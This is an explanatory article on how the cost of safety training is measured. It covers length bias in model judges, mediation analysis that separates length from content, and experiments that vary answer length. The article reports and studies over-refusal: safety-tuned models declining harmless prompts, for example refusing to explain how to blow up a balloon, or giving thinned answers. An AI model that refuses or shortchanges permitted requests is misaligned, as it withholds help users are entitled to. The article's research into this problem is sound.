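# Safety-utility tradeoffs and length bias in model judges: how much of the measured loss is real

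## How the cost of safety training is measured, and where answer length comes in

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then learns from sample exchanges to follow instructions. Safety training usually comes late in this process and aims to stop the model from giving harmful help, such as a plan for a burglary. It can also make the model less useful on harmless requests.

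Researchers often measure the loss of utility from safety training by having another language model pick the better of two answers. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, and safety training can make answers shorter. A lower score after safety training may therefore come from worse answers, the judge's bias towards length, or both.

### What a safety fine-tune does

A safety fine-tune is further training that aims to make a model refuse or soften harmful output. In the supervised form, developers pair each prompt with the answer they want and adjust the model until it gives those answers a high probability. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, write this as a quantity to minimise, which in its simplest form is −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), where xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ the desired answer and N the number of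 examples. The other common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which typically relies on a reward model that has learned from people's preferences to give an answer a numerical score. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards higher-scoring answers.

The training data can be quite small. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies, rephrased them as instructions, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo write safe responses, most of which were refusals. They then mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions. One of the safety prompts asks for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house. The desired answer apologizes, reminds the user about the law, and offers to help with something legal.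 It is 48 words long, far shorter than an answer that complied with the request would have been.

Other refusals are even shorter. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, edited 256 examples from the same dataset into several versions. In one version, they cut the explanation and kept only a stock refusal like "Sorry, but I can't help with that request". In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), refusals averaged 17 words in a condition with one fixed wording.

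Supervised training covers the whole sample answer, including its ending, so a model that trains on short refusals also learns to stop early on those prompts. The habit might also spread to harmless requests. The nearest evidence on this comes from *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). Some of the models in that study were trained on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and afterwards gave single-character replies even to unrelated prompts about safety. This shows that short outputs can carry over, but the case was extreme and the training data contained no refusals. Mixing thousands of full-length ordinary answers into the safety training data, as Bianchi and colleagues did, should make this carryover less likely.

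Not all safety data is short, either. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two safety datasets for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Its own DirectRefusal set pairs harmful questions with a brief, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal, while the other set, from SafeChain, has long chains of reasoning. A safety fine-tune therefore may not shorten answers, so researchers have to count the words before and after it.

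### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is any loss of usefulness or ability that safety training causes. The phrase is a little older than the research on such losses. Wiktionary traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Xie and colleagues credit the first study of the alignment tax to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Anthropic. It describes the general concern that "aligned models may be weaker than raw or unaligned models". The team put a long prompt before each question, containing fourteen sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. They also tried context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if that prompt were always there. They then ran standard tests with and without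 the intervention. Neither method is safety fine-tuning in the present sense. On coding problems, the prompt hurt small models and helped the two largest, which is why the paper has a heading for alignment "bonuses" alongside taxes. Askell and colleagues added that more intensive methods might still weaken models.

Usage has since become both broader and narrower. LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry also includes the extra developer time and computing power that an aligned system needs. Huang and colleagues use "safety tax" only for the reasoning accuracy that a model loses as it becomes safer.

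### Three measures of usefulness

The most direct measure is accuracy on tests with right answers. Bianchi and colleagues used BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and PIQA (physical common sense). Huang and colleagues used harder tests, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Scoring compares the model's final answer with a key, so a long correct answer scores no higher than a short one. These tests can't cover much of what people ask a model for, such as advice or a draft letter, because those requests have no answer key.

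Another measure is the rate of over-refusal, which means refusing or hedging on a harmless request. Researchers test for it with questions that only sound dangerous. XSTest, a widely used set, includes "Where can I shoot a photo?" and questions about killing weeds. The count can be crude. On one of their test sets, Bianchi and colleagues counted replies that opened with "No" or "I am sorry". Kim and Kim instead had a language model classify each reply, and did not count partial refusals or overly cautious replies as compliance. Neither method grades the answers that pass, so a thorough reply and a thin one both count as compliance.

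Judged helpfulness fills that gap. A judge is a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two; people who do this are called raters. The method became popular with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), the 2023 paper found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. A reward model can also compare two answers by scoring both, and the answer with the higher score wins.

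Bianchi and colleagues applied all three measures to the same models. As they added safety data, test accuracy and judged quality on ordinary instructions held roughly steady, but the models refused more harmless prompts. The apparent cost of safety training therefore depended on the measure used.

The measured loss also depends on the choice of prompts. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) point out in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that ordinary harmless tasks rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour, so a comparison on such tasks can miss the damage. They instead gave their judge answers to over-refusal prompts, which test safety training more sensitively but are less representative of everyday use.

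### One comparison, from prompt to win rate

Suppose a researcher gives the prompt "How do I kill the wasps in my shed?" to two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. The judge receives the question, the two answers under neutral labels such as A and B, and an instruction to choose the more helpful one. It replies with A, B or a tie.

One verdict is not enough, because judges also have a position bias. They tend to favour the answer in a certain position, often the first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this bias at as much as 10 to 15 percentage points. The usual remedy is to ask again with the answers swapped. If the judge picks the same answer both times, that answer wins. If its choice changes, the researcher records a tie or, in a variant that the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes, discards the pair. Askell and colleagues took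 similar care with human raters, randomising which model appeared as A and slowing the faster model to the pace of the slower one so that raters could not identify it by its speed.

The researcher repeats this over many prompts and works out the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, with ties counted as half:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ comparisons

Suppose the safety-trained version wins 105 of 300 comparisons, ties 60 and loses 135. If each tie counts as half a win, its win rate is (105 + 30) ÷ 300, or 45%, where 50% would mean parity. Yoon and colleagues instead report Safety Cost, which is how often the judge prefers the unaligned version. In this example it would be 55%, again with ties split evenly. A *judged drop* is a fall in a judge's score or in a win rate after safety training.

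Swapping the order of the two answers does not correct for length bias. The longer answer is just as long in second place, so a judge that favours length will pick it both times, and the procedure will record a consistent win.

### The puzzle in two answers

Here is an invented answer from the version before safety training:

The time to treat the wasp nest in your shed is dusk, when the wasps are inside and slow. You'll need gloves, long sleeves, goggles and a foaming wasp killer. You should spray the foam into the entrance of the nest, then leave at once. You can check the nest the next day and spray again if you see movement. If the nest is bigger than a football or anyone nearby is allergic to stings, a pest controller should deal with it.

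And one from the version after it:

You can treat the nest at dusk, wearing gloves and long sleeves, by spraying a foaming wasp killer into the entrance and leaving at once. If the nest is large, it's better to call a pest controller.

The judge prefers the first answer. The second is 53 words shorter, and 22 of the missing words are a closing sentence that gives no advice. The rest include the goggles, the next-day check and the allergy warning, which a reader might well want. The verdict alone does not show whether the judge preferred the first answer for its extra advice or its length.

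### Four possible causes of a judged drop

One possibility is that safety training has damaged the model's knowledge or abilities, so it now gets the chemistry wrong or fails at sums it once solved. Shorter answers can contribute to this loss. A model that works through a problem in writing may need the space, and if safety data teach it to reason briefly, it may reach more wrong answers.

A drop can also come from refusals. In an example from Kim and Kim, a model trained on refusals with explanations declined to answer "How do I blow up a balloon?" The same base model, trained on the explanations alone, gave step-by-step instructions. The base model already had the knowledge, and the wording of the training data determined whether the user got it. Refusals are usually short, so they also lower a model's average answer length. If a judge fairly penalizes them, a careless analyst could mistake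 that penalty for a bias against short answers.

Another loss is missing information in answers that do comply, as with the missing allergy warning. Yoon and colleagues treat this separately from explicit refusal, describing responses that look fully helpful but leave out what the unaligned version would have included. Counting refusals does not detect these omissions. However, a short answer is not necessarily worse, since Askell and colleagues' definition of "helpful" includes doing the task as concisely and efficiently as possible.

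The remaining cause, length bias, lies in the judge. The literature often calls it verbosity bias, and *LLMs-as-Judges* defines it as the tendency of both human and model judges to favour longer responses regardless of quality. The *length effect* is the whole influence of an answer's length on the verdict. Some of that influence is justified, because longer answers often contain more. Length bias is the part that careful human raters, or a test of content, would not support. In the wasp example, it would be any credit the judge gave for the closing sentence about patience and care.

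The measures differ in which of these causes they register:

| Cause | Accuracy on tests | Refusals of harmless prompts | Judged helpfulness | Loss to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | Falls | Little change | Falls, if the judge notices the errors | Yes |
| Refusal | Falls only where test questions set off refusals | Rises | Falls | Yes |
| Less information | Little change | Little change, unless hedging counts | Falls | Yes, if the missing content mattered |
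| Length bias | No change | No change | Falls, if answers got shorter | None |

In the strict sense, a model loses capability only when it can no longer do something. A model that refuses or gives a thin answer may still be able to give a full one. Yoon and colleagues rely on this when they make unaligned versions of released models by editing the weights to remove the tendency to refuse, which leaves most other abilities intact. If safety training had erased the underlying knowledge, removing the refusals would not bring it back.

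Refusals and missing information harm users even when the model could have given a better answer, because most users cannot edit a model's weights and may not know that a fuller answer exists. The remedies also differ. Fixing lost ability and over-refusal requires changes to the training, while asking for more detail may be enough to fix an answer that lacks it. Length bias requires a better judge, and a developer who mistakes it for a real loss may end up training the model to pad its answers.

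## What part of a judged drop runs through length

Finding the part of a judged drop that runs through length requires estimating what the score would have been if the safety training had not changed answer length. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when a treatment acts on a disease and also changes the patient's habits. They use mediation analysis, in which a mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. Here the cause is the safety fine-tune, the mediator is answer length, and the outcome is the judge's verdict.

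### The causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. This one has five main variables. A is the version of the model: 1 for the tuned version (after the safety fine-tune) and 0 for the untuned version (before it). R records whether the answer is a refusal, C is its content, L is its length, and Y is the verdict. The arrows are:

- A → R, A → C and A → L: the fine-tune can make the model refuse, leave out information, or say the same things in fewer words.
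- R → C and R → L: a refusal contains little of what the user wanted and is usually short.
- C → L: an extra step or warning takes up words.
- R → Y, C → Y and L → Y: the judge may react to a refusal, to what the answer contains, and to how long it is.

The prompt, X, affects everything except A.

The fine-tune can affect the judge's verdict through answer length (L) in several ways. It may tighten the wording, or it may remove content or cause a refusal, either of which shortens the answer. Any effect that doesn't pass through L counts as direct, even if it passes through refusal or content.

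*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses a similar graph for reward models but lets content and length affect each other. This is more realistic, because a writer with a word limit leaves things out, and a model that reasons more briefly may make more mistakes. If the only arrow runs from content to length, changing an answer's length means padding or tightening it without adding or removing information. The definitions below use this stricter meaning because it separates lost content from lost words. The allergy warning missing from the shorter wasp answer therefore counts as lost content, even though it also accounts for some of the missing words.

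### Total, direct and indirect effects

A pairwise verdict compares two answers, so the definitions need a fixed opponent, which here is the untuned version's answer to the same prompt. Y(a) is the probability that the judge prefers version a's answer to the opponent, with a tie counted as half. The average of Y(1) is the tuned version's win rate. Y(0) is 50%, because the untuned version's answer is compared with a copy of itself. Statisticians call Y(1) and Y(0) potential outcomes, meaning the outcomes each choice of version would produce.

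L(a) is the length of the answer that version a would write. Y(a, l) is the verdict that version a's answer would get if a researcher could set its length to l and change nothing else. E[ ] is the average over prompts.

| Effect | Definition | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] | The whole change in win rate that the fine-tune causes |
| Controlled direct effect at length l, CDE(l) | E[Y(1, l)] − E[Y(0, l)] | The change if every answer from both versions had length l |
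| Natural direct effect (NDE) | E[Y(1, L(0))] − E[Y(0, L(0))] | The change if the fine-tune altered everything except length |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | E[Y(1, L(1))] − E[Y(1, L(0))] | The further change when the tuned version's answers go from the untuned version's lengths to their own |

The natural effects add up to the total effect, because E[Y(1, L(0))] appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

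NDE + NIE = E[Y(1, L(1))] − E[Y(0, L(0))] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = TE

The middle step holds because setting an answer's length to the length it already has changes nothing.

*Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2019) illustrates the split between direct and indirect effects with an imaginary student, Bo. Bo's readiness for college is 4 without a preparation course and 9 with it. The course also raises Bo's self-awareness. If Bo took the course but self-awareness stayed at its level without the course, readiness would be 7. The natural direct effect is therefore 3 points (7 − 4), and the natural indirect effect, through self-awareness, is 2 (9 − 7).

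A second way to split the same total uses E[Y(0, L(1))], the verdict on the untuned version's answers at the tuned version's lengths. Its direct and indirect effects also sum to the total, but they can differ from those in the table if length matters more for one version's answers than for the other's. Nguyen and colleagues recommend the split in the table for researchers who assume there is a direct effect and want to know whether the mediator adds anything. For researchers who don't start from that assumption, they recommend reporting both splits. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) takes its direct effect from one split and its indirect effect from the other, so the two add up to the total only in special cases such as linear models.

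Controlled and natural direct effects can also differ. Pearl describes a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. Without the drug, the patient takes no aspirin, and at that level of aspirin the drug does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. If a doctor gave the patient aspirin both with and without the drug, the drug would work, so its controlled direct effect is not zero. Similarly, a judge might notice a missing warning in a 40-word answer but overlook the same omission in a 400-word one. The controlled direct effect would then depend on the length the researcher chose.

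A controlled direct effect suits a benchmark that compares many models at equal length. Splitting a judged drop into the part that runs through length and the part that doesn't calls for the natural effects, because they add up to the whole drop.

### What identical prompts secure

To estimate these effects from ordinary verdicts, a researcher has to rule out other explanations for the patterns in them. *Mediation Analysis* (VanderWeele, 2016) sets out four conditions for doing this, and *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) gives them in symbols. In the table, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a and a′ can each be either version.

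| Condition | In symbols | Effects that require it |
|---|---|---|
| No uncontrolled common cause of training and verdict | Y(a, l) ⊥ A, given X | All four |
| No uncontrolled common cause of length and verdict | Y(a, l) ⊥ L, given A and X | Controlled direct, natural direct, natural indirect |
| No uncontrolled common cause of training and length | L(a) ⊥ A, given X | Natural direct, natural indirect |
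| No common cause of length and verdict that training itself changes | Y(a, l) ⊥ L(a′), given X | Natural direct, natural indirect |

The last of these is called the cross-world condition, as in *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity* (2026), because it links a verdict under one version to a length under the other.

Both versions answer the same prompts, so differences in the prompts can't explain why the tuned version loses or why its answers are shorter. The total effect of tuning is therefore the tuned version's win rate minus 50%, apart from sampling error.

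But the researcher chose only the version of the model, not the length of its responses. VanderWeele shows why this matters with a trial that randomly assigned patients to receive cognitive behavioural therapy or not. The therapy reduced depression, but patients in the therapy group also took more antidepressants, so the drugs might have explained the benefit. A simple regression seemed to show that antidepressants made depression worse, almost certainly because the people taking them were in more difficult circumstances to begin with. Random assignment had made the therapy and control groups comparable, but not the people who did and did not take the drugs.

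Content can confound the estimate. When the tuned version's answer is much shorter than the untuned version's, it has often lost information as well. Unless the researcher measures content, the regression's estimate of the effect of length will include the judge's reaction to the lost information. *Does style matter?* (2024) gives an example from LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Writing out the reasoning for a problem can make an answer both longer and better, so some of the apparent effect of length may be an effect of quality. The error can also go the other way. If a model rambles on questions it can't answer, its long answers will tend to be bad, and the regression will understate how much the judge likes length.

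Suppose all four conditions did hold. Pearl shows that in a simple graph the natural direct effect is then an average of the gaps between versions at each length, weighted by how often the untuned version writes at that length:

NDE = Σ [E(Y | A = 1, L = l) − E(Y | A = 0, L = l)] × P(L = l | A = 0)

The sum runs over all lengths l. If the untuned version writes short answers to 30% of prompts and long ones to 70%, and the gap is −1 point for short answers and −6 for long ones, the natural direct effect is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × (−6) = −4.5 points.

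Pearl points out that measuring a natural direct effect without further assumptions would require testing the same people with and without the treatment, which is rarely feasible. But a researcher can easily run the tuned and untuned versions of a language model on the same prompt and learn both L(0) and L(1), apart from random variation between answers. If someone could rewrite each tuned answer to the untuned version's length without changing anything else, the judge's verdicts on the rewritten answers would give E[Y(1, L(0))] directly, without the cross-world condition.

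*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes how difficult it is to turn a response of length 100 into an equivalent one of length 50. The method of shortening also matters, because a judge may treat an answer that stops mid-sentence after 40 words differently from one written to be 40 words long.

### Why refusals are a special problem

Refusals violate the cross-world condition because the fine-tune changes how often the model refuses, and a refusal affects both the length of the answer and the judge's verdict on it.

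When the untuned version answers a prompt and the tuned version refuses it, Y(1, L(0)) is the verdict the refusal would get if it were as long as the untuned version's answer. Ordinary data contain few refusals that long, and the averages for the two versions can't generally be combined to recover the missing verdict. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved a general result of this kind in 2005, according to *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014). Recording every refusal does not solve the problem, because the usual methods require that no variable like refusal exists, measured or unmeasured, as *Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding* (2018) explains.

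In an invented example, the tuned version refuses 20% of the prompts and wins 5% of those comparisons. On the other 80%, its answers are exactly as long as the untuned version's, and it wins 48.75%. Its overall win rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 48.75% = 40%, which is 10 points below an even 50%. Refusals account for 9 of those points and the other answers for 1.

The judge in this example may penalize refusals and give no weight to length. Even so, a regression of the verdict on the length difference, with no variable for refusals, would make nearly the whole drop look like an effect of length. The tuned version loses heavily when its answer is shorter and almost breaks even when the lengths match, so the regression predicts a win rate of 48.75% at equal length.

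Adding refusal to the regression as an ordinary control causes a different problem. The regression then compares answers with the same refusal status, so the estimated effect of the fine-tune leaves out the harm it does by causing refusals. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* describes the same dilemma in a medical setting, where omitting the extra variable would confound the analysis, but treating it as an ordinary confounder would also be wrong.

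There are several ways around this, and each gives something up:

- **Prompts that both versions answer.** Because both versions run on every prompt, a researcher can see which prompts neither of them refused and study length on those alone. The result applies only to those prompts, and the cost of refusals needs a separate figure.
- **Interventional effects.** These replace each answer's own counterfactual length with a random draw from the lengths that one version gives to similar prompts. They don't need the cross-world condition, but as Nguyen and colleagues explain, they do not generally add up to the total effect.
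- **Refusal and length as a joint mediator.** The direct and joint indirect effects then add up to the total, as in *Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators under Unmeasured Mediator-Outcome Confounding* (2022), but the joint effect does not show how much belongs to length.
- **A monotonicity assumption.** In this setting it would mean that the fine-tune never turns a refusal into an answer. *Efficient and flexible estimation of natural mediation effects under intermediate confounding* (2022) uses a constraint of this type for patients who do not follow their assigned treatment.

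For judged drops, the split by prompt is the most practical of these because it needs only the data the comparison already produces. It doesn't resolve the difficulty with content, which has the same position in the graph as refusal. The fine-tune changes both, and both affect length and verdict. Content is harder to measure than refusal, which a researcher can record as a yes or a no.

### Length effect and length bias

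Working out how much of the natural indirect effect is a mistake by the judge requires a standard for how much length should matter, even if the effect is estimated perfectly.

Wang and colleagues define length bias strictly. They want a reward model to satisfy r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)), where r is the score, T is the prompt with its answer, and z and z′ are any two lengths. By this standard, any effect of length on the score, with content held constant, is bias.

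Setting a judge's length coefficient to zero may be too strict, because it would remove justified preferences along with unjustified ones. A beginner might follow instructions more easily when they are spelled out, while an expert would find the same text tiresome, so a careful rater could have good reason to care about length itself. Content is also hard to measure, so a length coefficient estimated from ordinary answers usually includes some reaction to content.

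*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues for correcting judges relative to human preferences. If people and judges both value a feature, removing its effect from the judge's scores can make those scores agree less with people's. Length bias is then the effect of length on the judge's scores minus its effect on the scores of careful human raters who saw the same answers.

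To look for that excess, a researcher can subtract the human score from the judge's score for each answer and check whether the difference rises with length. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates this on simulated scores for 120 short written requests, with a length bias deliberately built in. The judges' combined scores correlated at 0.88 with the average human score and passed the usual checks on agreement, but the difference still grew by 0.23 points, on a scale from 0 to 5, for about every 9.5 extra words. The simulation shows that a judge can agree well with people overall and still give longer answers too much credit, but it doesn't measure how biased real judges are.

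Kim and colleagues instead classify individual preferences. They treat a reward model's preference for a longer answer as acceptable if the content is better, and as a sign of length bias if the content is equal or worse. This tests whether a verdict is defensible, but it can't always identify the cause. The longer wasp answer has better content, so a preference for it counts as acceptable even if the judge picked it only because it was longer.

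With this distinction in place, two opposite errors become possible when someone reads a judged drop.

One approach is to count the whole drop as alignment tax, without adjusting for length. This overstates the harm to users if the judge scores longer answers too highly.

The other approach is to remove the entire length effect and treat what remains as the real loss, which can understate that loss. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression to predict the win rate at equal lengths, and it reports an extreme example from its own method. Cutting most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters left it with a win rate of 3.7%, but the adjustment without a safeguard raised that to 25.9%. The regression attributed much of the loss to length, although the answers were bad because most of their content was gone. A safeguard in the final method reduced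 the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate. Safety training rarely does anything so drastic, but if it removes useful details, full adjustment can hide that loss in the same way.

### A worked example

Suppose the tuned version wins 40% of its comparisons with the untuned version, and its chance of winning is the same on every prompt. Logistic regression, the usual method for win-or-lose outcomes, adds the effects of different factors as log-odds. The log-odds of a 40% win rate are ln(0.40 ÷ 0.60) = −0.405, and the log-odds of a 50% win rate are 0.

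Suppose the tuned version's answers are 0.6 units shorter on every prompt, on a normalised scale, and refusals play no part. Suppose also that the judge's length coefficient is 0.5, so each extra unit of length adds 0.5 to the log-odds. This coefficient would have to come from other pairs of answers, since a regression can't estimate the effect of a difference that never varies.

Length contributes 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.30 to the log-odds. Removing all of it leaves −0.105, which corresponds to a win rate of 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.105), or about 47.4%. An analyst who stopped here would report a real loss of only 2.6 points.

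Suppose careful raters judging the same kinds of answers have a length coefficient of 0.3. Only the model judge's excess over that, 0.2, is length bias. It contributes 0.2 × (−0.6) = −0.12 to the log-odds, and removing it leaves −0.285, or a win rate of about 42.9%.

| Stage | Log-odds | Win rate | Points recovered at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts as they stand | −0.405 | 40.0% | |
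| Length bias removed | −0.285 | 42.9% | 2.9 |
| Rest of the length effect also removed | −0.105 | 47.4% | 4.5 |
| Parity | 0 | 50.0% | 2.6 |

The 10-point drop therefore consists of 2.9 points of length bias, 4.5 points of length effect that raters share, and 2.6 points not caused by length. Careful raters would recognise the last two parts, a loss of 7.1 points. The unadjusted drop overstates that loss by 2.9 points, while removing the entire length effect understates it by 4.5.

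If the judge's coefficient of 0.5 measured only the causal effect of length, the natural indirect effect would be −7.4 points and the natural direct effect −2.6. If the coefficient also includes some reaction to content, as coefficients estimated from ordinary answers usually do, part of the 7.4 points comes from lost content. Comparing the judge with raters helps because the raters react to that content too, but the comparison isolates length bias only if the judge and the raters give the content the same weight.

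The figures also depend on the prompts being alike. Suppose the tuned version won 5% of comparisons on half the prompts and 75% on the other half. The average would still be 40%, but removing the same −0.30 from the log-odds would raise it to only 43.4%, because a given change in log-odds has less effect on win rates far from 50%. Researchers should therefore apply the correction to each prompt before averaging. VanderWeele also warns that when an outcome is common, as wins are here, adding a variable to a logistic regression can change the other coefficients even if that variable is neither a mediator nor a confounder. Comparing the fine-tune's coefficient before and after adding length is thus an unreliable way to measure how much of the effect runs through length.

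Subtracting 0.3 from 0.5 also assumes that the judge and the raters are equally consistent. Less consistent raters have smaller coefficients for every feature, including length. Maia Polo and colleagues allow for this in their model, where the judge's score equals a scale factor, β, times the human score, plus separate terms for length and other features. If β were 1.5 in the invented example, the raters' 0.3 would correspond to 0.45 on the judge's scale. The excess would be only 0.05, and length bias would account for about 0.7 points of the drop instead of 2.9.

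LMSYS estimated a length coefficient of 0.267 for Chatbot Arena voters, or 0.249 after also controlling for formatting such as headers and lists. These voters clearly tended to choose longer answers. The estimates can't be used directly in this calculation, because LMSYS normalised length in its own way and website visitors may not read as carefully as raters with instructions.

Model judges may even reward length less than people do. Maia Polo and colleagues compared six model judges with people on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and on BigGen Bench, a set of answers that human annotators scored. After controlling for other features of the answers, they found that all six judges gave longer answers less credit than people did on both datasets. The data are observational, and the team presents the results as associations, not causal effects. But the BigGen Bench result is hard to attribute to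 careless voting, because its annotators used detailed rubrics.

A negative excess would reverse the direction of the correction. If the careful raters in the example had a length coefficient of 0.6, the judge would be penalising the tuned version's short answers too little. Correcting for this would lower the win rate from 40% to 38.6%, making the real loss 11.4 points, larger than the judged drop of 10 points.

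## Experiments that change the length of answers

A regression on ordinary answers can't easily separate the effect of length from that of content. An experimenter can instead change the length deliberately, but the result depends on what else changes with it. A model asked to write less will usually leave things out, so the content changes too. Padding a finished answer with empty words keeps the information the same, so any change in the verdict comes from the padding.

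### Asking for shorter or longer answers

The best-known experiment of this kind uses AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions of the sort people give a chatbot. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. Dubois and colleagues ran six models three times: with no extra instruction, with a request to "Answer with as much detail as possible", and with a request to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information. These are the raw win rates, before any correction for length:

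| Model | Concise | No extra instruction | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Each model had the same weights in all three runs, but GPT-4 Turbo lost 27 points with the concise prompt and gained 14 with the detailed one. With no extra instruction, it scored 34 points higher than Claude 2.1, yet Claude 2.1 with the detailed prompt scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo with the concise one. A safety fine-tune that only taught a model to write briefly could therefore cause a large drop in its judged score, even if the model refused nothing and lost no ability.

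The content of the answers could also change, though. An answer can keep everything necessary and still lose a useful example or a second option, so part of the 27 points may be a fair penalty. The figures for Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, also suggest that extra words alone don't raise the score much. Alpaca 7B may have had little worth adding, or it may have followed the instructions less closely. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, so these results don't show how current judges behave.

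Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, varied length in finer steps. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same 805 instructions within each of five word-count ranges, then compare these answers with its default ones, which averaged 364 words.

| Words requested | Average words written | Win rate against default answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% |
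| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% |

The answers in the 200–400 range were about as long as the default ones and nearly tied with them, so the word limit itself did little harm. Answers lost 27 points when cut from 355 words to 146, but gained 4 when cut from 913 to 708. If other judges behave similarly, the same cut in length will hurt a model that already writes briefly much more than one that writes long answers. Here too, the content changed along with the word count.

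### Length as a stand-in for information

Hu and colleagues argue that the judge rewards length mostly because longer answers carry more information. They split the quality of an answer z to an instruction x, as a judge perceives it, into two parts:

quality(z | x) ∝ desirability(z | x) + information mass(z | x)

Desirability is the probability that the judge would accept the answer. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. The team measured it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer a reader could not have predicted from the instruction. Repeating a sentence makes an answer longer but adds no information mass.

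The experiments on desirability kept information mass about the same and made the answers worse in other ways. One version repeated GPT-4 Turbo's answer three times in a row, which tripled the length without changing the content, and the win rate against the single copy fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost clearly, as did toxic, biased and illogical ones.

They then varied the amount of information by prompting for either brief answers on the crucial points or comprehensive ones. The brief answers won 16.0% of comparisons with the default answers, and the comprehensive ones won 65.8%.

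Together, these results count against the idea that the judge simply gives longer answers higher scores. But copying an answer three times is a crude test. The repetition is obvious, and a penalty for it could hide a weaker preference for length. Padding that a reader would barely notice might still raise the score.

The formula is also hard to disprove. It starts as an assumption, and any result that information mass doesn't explain can be attributed to desirability. For example, the 800–1,000-word answers had the highest entropy but won less often than the 600–800-word ones, which Hu and colleagues attribute to lower desirability, such as weaker consistency. Entropy also counts information the user doesn't need. In one of their examples, a user asked whether a tweet was offensive, and GPT-4 Turbo chose a reply of more than 500 words, while people chose a much shorter one.

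Reward models show a similar pattern. Hu and colleagues scored GPT-4 Turbo's concise, default and detailed answers with ten widely used reward models. The average scores were 1.16, 3.23 and 4.09, and all ten models scored the concise answers lowest and the detailed answers highest. The averages mean little, because each reward model has its own scale. The content wasn't fixed here either, so the higher scores may partly be fair credit for extra information. The team also looked at 14 preference datasets of the kind used to train reward models, and found that the preferred answers were generally longer than the rejected ones.

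If judges reward information, they should still be unfair when the answers are equally long. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested this with judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly says that the picture doesn't show the name, and the other makes one up. The judge picked the made-up name, although the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly.

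For each judge, the team measured accuracy on pairs where human annotators preferred the more informative answer, then subtracted accuracy on pairs where the annotators preferred the less informative one. For GPT-4o the gap was 59.0 points, and making the two answers equally long reduced it to 44.6. Across four judges and two benchmarks, equalizing length removed 17% to 39% of the gap. Most of the preference for more informative answers therefore did not depend on length, and it held even when the extra detail was false. The questions were about images, so the size of the effect may differ for text. But a safety-trained model that declines to guess could lose to a more confident, less accurate version even when their answers are equally long.

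Judges can credit an answer for seeming rich in information even when it is irrelevant to the question. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) paired long medical answers, unchanged, with unrelated questions, and that some judges still gave the answers high scores.

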